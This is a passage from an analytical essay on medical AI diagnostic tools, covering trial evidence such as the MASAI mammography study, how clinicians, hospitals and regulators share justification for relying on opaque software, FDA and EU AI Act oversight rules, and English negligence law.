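These trials measured process, accuracy and outcomes. *Process measures* cover how the work goes, such as the number of readings, the hours until a report or the quality of the notes. Accuracy is whether the diagnoses are correct, and outcomes are what happens to the patients.

Process measures are the easiest to collect, because every patient contributes to them and results come in quickly, but by themselves they are weak evidence about patients. MASAI's 44% cut in readings is a good reason to adopt the scheme only because the trial also showed that cancer detection did not fall.

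Outcomes matter more than accuracy when deciding whether to use a tool. A scheme that finds more cancers but saves nobody from illness or death would not be worth adopting. But outcomes are often poor evidence of whether a diagnosis was true. A patient with a cold who gets antibiotics for a supposed bacterial infection will recover, and a patient with a correctly diagnosed cancer may still die. A clinician deciding whether to *believe* her software's diagnoses therefore learns more from comparing them with biopsies than from counting the patients who felt better after two weeks.

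Interval cancers are useful partly because each one is an illness that screening failed to catch in time, and counting them also helps show how often a clear result was wrong. But the outcome that matters most is death from breast cancer, and MASAI has not yet shown any effect on that.

### Another hospital, version or patient

MASAI tested one AI system with one make of mammography machine in one country, and its mostly experienced radiologists recall only about 2% of women. In its comparison group, two radiologists read each scan. A country that uses one radiologist per scan would have no second readings to save, and its gain in cancer detection might be larger or smaller. In a Korean study of single reading, detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 with AI support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, pools MASAI with this study and a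 Swedish one in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. The average is a 13% rise in detection, with a plausible range from a 17% fall to a 55% rise. The reviewers advise against using this figure because the three studies addressed different questions. A hospital would do better to find the trial whose workflow is closest to its own.

Even with the same software, the scheme may work differently elsewhere. The manufacturer had set Transpara to give about a tenth of scans each score, but only 7.2% of the scans in MASAI scored 10. If 12% scored 10 at another hospital, its radiologists would have to do many more second readings. A new version could also shift the scores, and update opacity makes such shifts hard to foresee.

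This problem is worse in the LLM trials. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a benchmark for their time, since newer models are likely to reason better than GPT-4o. Brodeur and colleagues switched AMIE to a faster model after 50 patients because the original was too slow, so their 90% is an average over two systems. Better models would probably give better advice, but a benefit in primary care would still be hard to show when illnesses are as minor as colds and follow-up lasts only 14 days. That difficulty is more likely to carry over to new versions than the measured effect is.

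Clinicians also have to use a tool for it to improve diagnosis. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomised 205 British general practices to receive AI stethoscopes or carry on as usual. The stethoscope records the heart's sounds and electrical activity for 15 seconds and reports whether there are signs of three heart conditions. After a year, practices with the device had diagnosed no more heart failure than those without it. Practices with the device had used it for 12,725 examinations among about 702,000 registered patients, or fewer than two per 100.

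Patients whom doctors examined with the stethoscope were more likely to be diagnosed with heart failure. This association is much weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because doctors are more likely to use the device when a patient is breathless or has swollen ankles. The overall randomised result doesn't show that the stethoscope is inaccurate. A doctor interpreting a positive result needs to know the device's sensitivity and specificity, while a health service considering buying thousands of them should worry about how many will go unused.

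How well a result applies to a particular patient depends on who took part. The AMIE study left out people who were pregnant, had mental health complaints, did not have English as their main language or had only a phone to chat on, and its participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients. The Kenyan patients attended private city clinics that already audited their care, so a rural public clinic might gain more from AI Consult, or might lack the staff and equipment to act on its advice. MASAI enrolled nearly everyone who came for screening, which is a great strength. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity in women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it, which is some evidence that the scheme helps these women too, though probably from only a few dozen cancers in each group. The trial did not record ethnicity, so we can't know from it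 whether the scheme works equally well for women of different ethnicities.

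## How justification is shared among clinicians, hospitals and regulators

A radiologist who relies on the MASAI results trusts the researchers' figures and her hospital's assurance that the software works on the local machines. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in the 1980s that experts ordinarily know things in this way. He held that if you have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons for a claim, you have good reasons to believe it yourself, even if you could not understand theirs.

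Surgeons already trust pathologists' reports without being able to reconstruct the reasoning behind them, and a pathologist may be unable to say how he recognised a tumour. Hanhart and Zohar (2026) argue in *When the Algorithm Speaks First* that relying on opaque software differs in three ways: nobody can question the software or hold it to account, its mistakes affect whole groups of patients at once, and the evidence for its reliability concerns a population, whereas the doctor has to diagnose one person.

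### A colleague's report and a program's output

Hardwig argues that experts deserve belief partly because of their character and partly because their profession punishes incompetence. Software has no character and can't be deterred by punishment, but the people behind it can lose their reputations or face lawsuits. Hanhart and Zohar accept this, and say that a doctor can properly trust the developer, the regulator and the hospital, who can answer for their work. They say the doctor should only rely on the software's output, rather than trust it, and should keep checking it.

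Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists using AI software in three departments of a teaching hospital. The software often disagreed with the radiologists, but they worked out how its findings related to their own in only one department. In the other two, they accepted the output without scrutiny or dismissed it. Hanhart and Zohar attribute the difference to the images. A radiologist reading a chest CT could scroll through neighbouring slices, adjust the contrast and look at earlier scans, while one reading a single hand X-ray had almost no further information to examine.

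The software could not answer questions in any of the three departments, so clinicians benefited from having other evidence to examine. A radiologist with an unexplained software flag and the whole CT scan may be better placed than a surgeon who has only an absent radiologist's written report. A colleague's ability to answer questions is an advantage, but it matters less when the clinician can check the evidence herself.

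The second difference is that the software's mistakes can be concentrated in one group of patients. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, and 100 of them belong to a group that was rare in the software's training data. Human readers miss 10% of cases in every group, or 100 in all. The software also misses 100 cases, but 55 of them are in the small group, so a patient in that group is more likely than not to get a false all-clear. A second radiologist might catch the disease, but a second hospital with the same software would probably repeat the mistake.

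Once a hospital knows about concentrated mistakes, it can avoid them by no longer using the software for the small group affected, whereas it can't list in advance the scans that a tired radiologist will misread. People also share blind spots, such as very faint tumours. One of Hanhart and Zohar's two examples, the Epic sepsis model, doesn't support their point. The model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis, but that figure does not show that the misses were concentrated in particular groups. Their other example, the score that used medical spending as a proxy for need, supports their point much better.

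Hanhart and Zohar illustrate the third difference with an imagined trainee eye doctor whose patient is 58 and has had diabetes for 15 years. IDx-DR, a system that analyses photographs of the retina without a physician, finds no sign of eye disease. In its main trial, the system had a reported sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7%. Hanhart and Zohar say the trainee cannot determine whether to rely on this result from the trial, the regulator's authorisation or the hospital's purchase.

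That claim is too strong. If 10% of such patients have the disease, the trial's figures imply that this patient has about a 1.5% chance of having it after a negative result. If 30% have it, the chance is nearly 6%. A radiologist's report has similar support, because we believe it partly because radiologists like him are usually right. The figures don't account for anything unusual about the case. Here, the photograph's quality was near the bottom of the range on which researchers had tested the system. A colleague might have mentioned the poor picture, but with IDx-DR the trainee has to discover the problem herself.

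So the trainee needs more than trust in the regulator and the hospital to rely on an output, but perhaps not much more. She needs grounds for thinking that this patient and this photograph resemble those in the tests. If she needed much more than that, doctors could hardly rely on a potassium test result either.

### Who can vouch for what

The argument for believing a flag has several premises, and usually no one person can vouch for all of them:

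| | Can vouch for | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The error rates in its tests, and which patients and machines it tested | How each hospital uses the tool |
| Regulator | That the tests support the use the developer claims | Whether each hospital's patients and machines are similar |
| Hospital | That the tool works on local machines and patients, and still does | Flaws in the developer's data |
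| Clinician | That this patient and this scan are of the kind tested | Whether the other three have done their part |

A radiologist who is 90% sure of each of the four parts, and treats them as independent, should be only about 66% sure that all four are sound. She could also mistakenly count the same evidence several times. A published paper, a regulator's clearance and a hospital's purchase may all depend on one study by the developer. In that case they are not three independent endorsements, and a flaw in the study would undermine all of them.

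Shared justification fails most easily when each party assumes that another has checked. Suppose the developer of the mammogram software tested it on one make of scanner and said so in the instructions. The regulator cleared it on that evidence and expected hospitals to test it locally. A hospital with a different make assumes that the clearance covers its scanners, and its radiologists assume that the hospital ran a test. On that hospital's scanners, the software's sensitivity is 60% instead of 90%. If 100 of 10,000 women screened there have cancer, the software misses 40 of them instead of 10, and it may be years before anybody notices.

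Nobody in this example was very unreasonable. The radiologists had some reason to think the hospital had good reasons to believe the software's all-clears, so by Hardwig's principle they had some reason to believe them too. But nobody had any evidence about how the software performed on the new scanner. A radiologist who asked only whether anyone had validated the software would have been told "yes", which was true but misleading. Asking who had tested it on the new scanner, and what they found, could have revealed the lack of evidence.

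Wide use can create the same illusion. Hundreds of hospitals used the Epic sepsis model before the test in Michigan found that it performed poorly. A hospital that took this as a sign that others had tested the model was relying on hospitals that may have made the same assumption.

Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, criticise what they call the *ordinary evidence model*, in which doctors treat the output of an approved tool like any other medical evidence and need not know how its designers worked. Their main objections are that it's unclear whom to blame when the tool is wrong, and that doctors can't properly explain an opaque output to patients. A more practical objection, from the scanner example, is that approval and a trained doctor are not enough if nobody is responsible for the local test.

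Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, similarly argue that a "human in the loop" is not enough for control, and that developers, managers, doctors and patients may have to share it. One of their conditions is that at least one person understands what the system can actually do and recognises their moral responsibility for it. That condition is necessary, but it would not have protected the hospital in the example, because an engineer at the manufacturer could have met it without ever hearing about the new scanner. People can divide the justification among themselves only if the parts are combined somewhere.

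### The American condition: independent review

American law leaves the regulator out of the chain for some software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted certain decision support from regulation as a medical device. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, revised its guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026, superseding the 2022 version. It issued the current text, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January. To qualify for the exemption, software must meet four criteria:

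1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations, without replacing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

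The mammogram reader fails the first criterion, so it remains a device no matter how clear the explanations it provides are. A program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values could qualify as non-device software.

The fourth criterion is an epistemic condition, and its effect depends on what "basis" means. If the basis is how the software got from this patient's data to the recommendation, no opaque tool can qualify. The FDA reads the word more broadly. It recommends that developers describe, in plain language, the intended patients, the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, and that the software point out missing or unexpected data for the patient. A computational reliabilist would recognise much of this as reliability indicators, and the developer of an opaque tool could supply it. But the FDA adds that a clear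 view of how the logic applied to the patient will help the professional, and an opaque tool can't provide one. The guidance is not binding and allows other approaches, so an opaque program may be able to qualify, though its developer could not be sure.

A doctor who reads that a program named the right disease in 80% of difficult cases learns how far to rely on it, but nothing that would help her reach the diagnosis without it. Validation results therefore support the kind of reliance that the criterion is meant to prevent. To rely primarily on her own judgement, she needs findings about the patient that she can weigh herself, such as a swollen calf that points to a clot.

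Doctors also need time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion for exemption from device regulation, because the professional is unlikely to have that time. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack from ordinary records may be exempt, while one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours remains a device. This distinction is sensible, but it accounts only for how urgent the decision is, not for how busy the doctor is. A family doctor with a full waiting room may have no more time for a routine case than for an emergency. The criterion also concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, and does not require anyone to check whether doctors do review the basis.

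This makes it more likely that nobody except the developer has examined the basis for a program's advice. The law exempts such a program from review as a device on the understanding that the clinician can review its advice, but she may assume that any program on a hospital computer must have passed the FDA's review, and so not look at its basis herself.

### The European condition: competent oversight

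The EU's AI Act sets epistemic requirements for people as well as software. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the Act's rule on human oversight, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stay aware of automation bias.

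The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the "deployer", here the hospital. The hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. It must also monitor the system, ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. In the scanner example, these duties would have made it much harder for the hospital to assume that the regulator had done everything.

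The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI do not apply to medical devices yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS lists medical devices among these products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start date by a year, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also weakened a separate duty on staff training. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

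The rules could change again before they apply. A June 2026 progress report from the Council of the European Union, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices*, describes a Commission proposal to limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. Several governments support the proposal, and the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

An opaque tool could meet the European condition more easily than the American one, because Article 14 does not require the overseer to follow how the tool gets from input to output. A radiologist interprets a flag correctly if she knows that in her screening programme it means a 15% chance of cancer, not a diagnosis. Malfunctions are harder for her to notice, so finding them falls mainly to the hospital.

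Hurried clinicians are a bigger problem. The radiologists in the German screening study spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the software had tagged as normal. They had the training and authority to overrule it, and sometimes did, so there was some oversight. But neither article sets a minimum time or requires a test of whether overseers catch mistakes. The "support" in Article 26 might include enough time to do the job, but the article does not say so.

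Hanhart and Zohar suggest examining a clinician's competence by asking her which population the developers tested the system on, whether her patient belongs to it, and under what condition she would not rely on the output. They also want hospitals to ask, before buying a system, what a clinician could do if she doubted its verdict. These are good questions, but a clinician could answer them well and still miss errors. A hospital would learn more by planting known mistakes among the outputs on old cases and counting how many the clinician rejects.

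### Liability for following a wrong output

When a wrong diagnosis harms a patient, a court has to decide whether the doctor acted reasonably, which is closer to asking whether her belief was justified than whether it was true. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, examines this question in English law. Under the 1957 *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. Under the 1997 *Bolitho* case, that opinion must also have a logical basis. The patient has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard and that this probably caused the harm. The article does not cover LLMs, and much of it proposes how courts should apply these tests to AI.

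Berz imagines a clinician who orders no further tests because a diagnostic tool has not flagged a brain tumour. The patient has a tumour, and by the time anyone finds it the harm is irreversible. If the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, had recommended the tool, the clinician's reliance on it would at first sight be reasonable. It could still be negligent if she had used the tool outside its intended scope or on a kind of patient for whom nobody had validated it, or if other findings contradicted its result. A clinician who ignores these defeaters has weaker grounds for her belief and a weaker legal defence.

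Berz also suggests that when the consequences are grave, the doctor may have a duty to investigate further simply because the software shows no rationale. Taken literally, this would be a heavy burden in screening, where a missed cancer is always grave and the software clears most women without giving reasons. The duty is more reasonable where another test is cheap or the doctor already has some cause for suspicion.

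### Liability for ignoring a better tool

Berz argues that a doctor is not negligent merely for not using, or not following, a tool that is statistically better than doctors. She has a duty to use one only if regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information about its scope, data and limits. If she then declines to use it, she has to give a reason, such as that the tool was unavailable, the patient refused it or the case lay outside its design, and "mere unease" is not enough. She has a duty to follow a particular output only if she can also understand, in clinical terms, why the tool produced it.

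These limits exist partly because a tool can improve the average result and still harm groups who were rare in its training data. An individual doctor also often can't adopt a tool alone, since the National Health Service has identified 29 compliance steps for deploying AI, 20 of them required by law. Berz also argues that a tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor, so its superiority would have to be decisive for that doctor and the patient being treated.

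The last argument is weaker than it looks on the standard of care. English law compares a doctor with an ordinary skilled member of the profession, and Berz notes that this spares courts from tailoring the standard to each person's experience. Most doctors who think they are better than the software will also have no figures to prove it. The argument is stronger on causation. Suppose that a doctor finds 80 of 100 cancers, and that the software would find the same 80 and 8 of the other 20. The software is clearly better, with a sensitivity of 88%. But if the doctor missed a patient's cancer, the software would have had only a 40% chance of finding it, so the patient could not show that using it would probably have helped.

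Causation is easier to prove if the software was running and the doctor overruled it, because there is a record of what the software found. But hindsight can then make a reasonable decision look careless. In the flagged mammogram case, the woman's chance of cancer was just under 4% after the radiologist had read the scan as normal. If the radiologist dismissed 100 such flags, she would be right in about 96 cases, but the court would hear only about the cancers she missed. The court should ask whether 4% was above a reasonable threshold for recall.

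The requirement for an interpretable output is the most doubtful of the conditions. Berz suggests that heat maps and methods such as LIME and SHAP can provide the necessary link to clinical reasoning. In the experiment with deliberately biased models, however, heat maps did little to protect clinicians from wrong advice, and Hanhart and Zohar report that two thirds of the participants didn't know that a model could be biased in this way. A developer could therefore satisfy the condition with a picture that doesn't help anyone judge the output. The condition would also free a doctor from any duty to follow a very well-validated tool if its output wasn't interpretable, although the lack of an explanation probably wouldn't excuse her for ignoring a dangerous potassium result. A better test would be whether she had good evidence that the tool was reliable for patients like hers, and whether she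 had a specific reason to doubt it this time.

Courts can ask this only if someone has kept the evidence. Berz argues that when a party fails to preserve or disclose information under its control, a court may draw conclusions against that party, so that a hospital or developer does not gain from a system's opacity. Article 26 requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and at least six months. Six months would be much too short for breast screening, because some of the interval cancers in MASAI were diagnosed nearly two years after a clear result. By then, a hospital that had kept its logs for only six months could not show which version of the software had analysed the scan or what result it had given.
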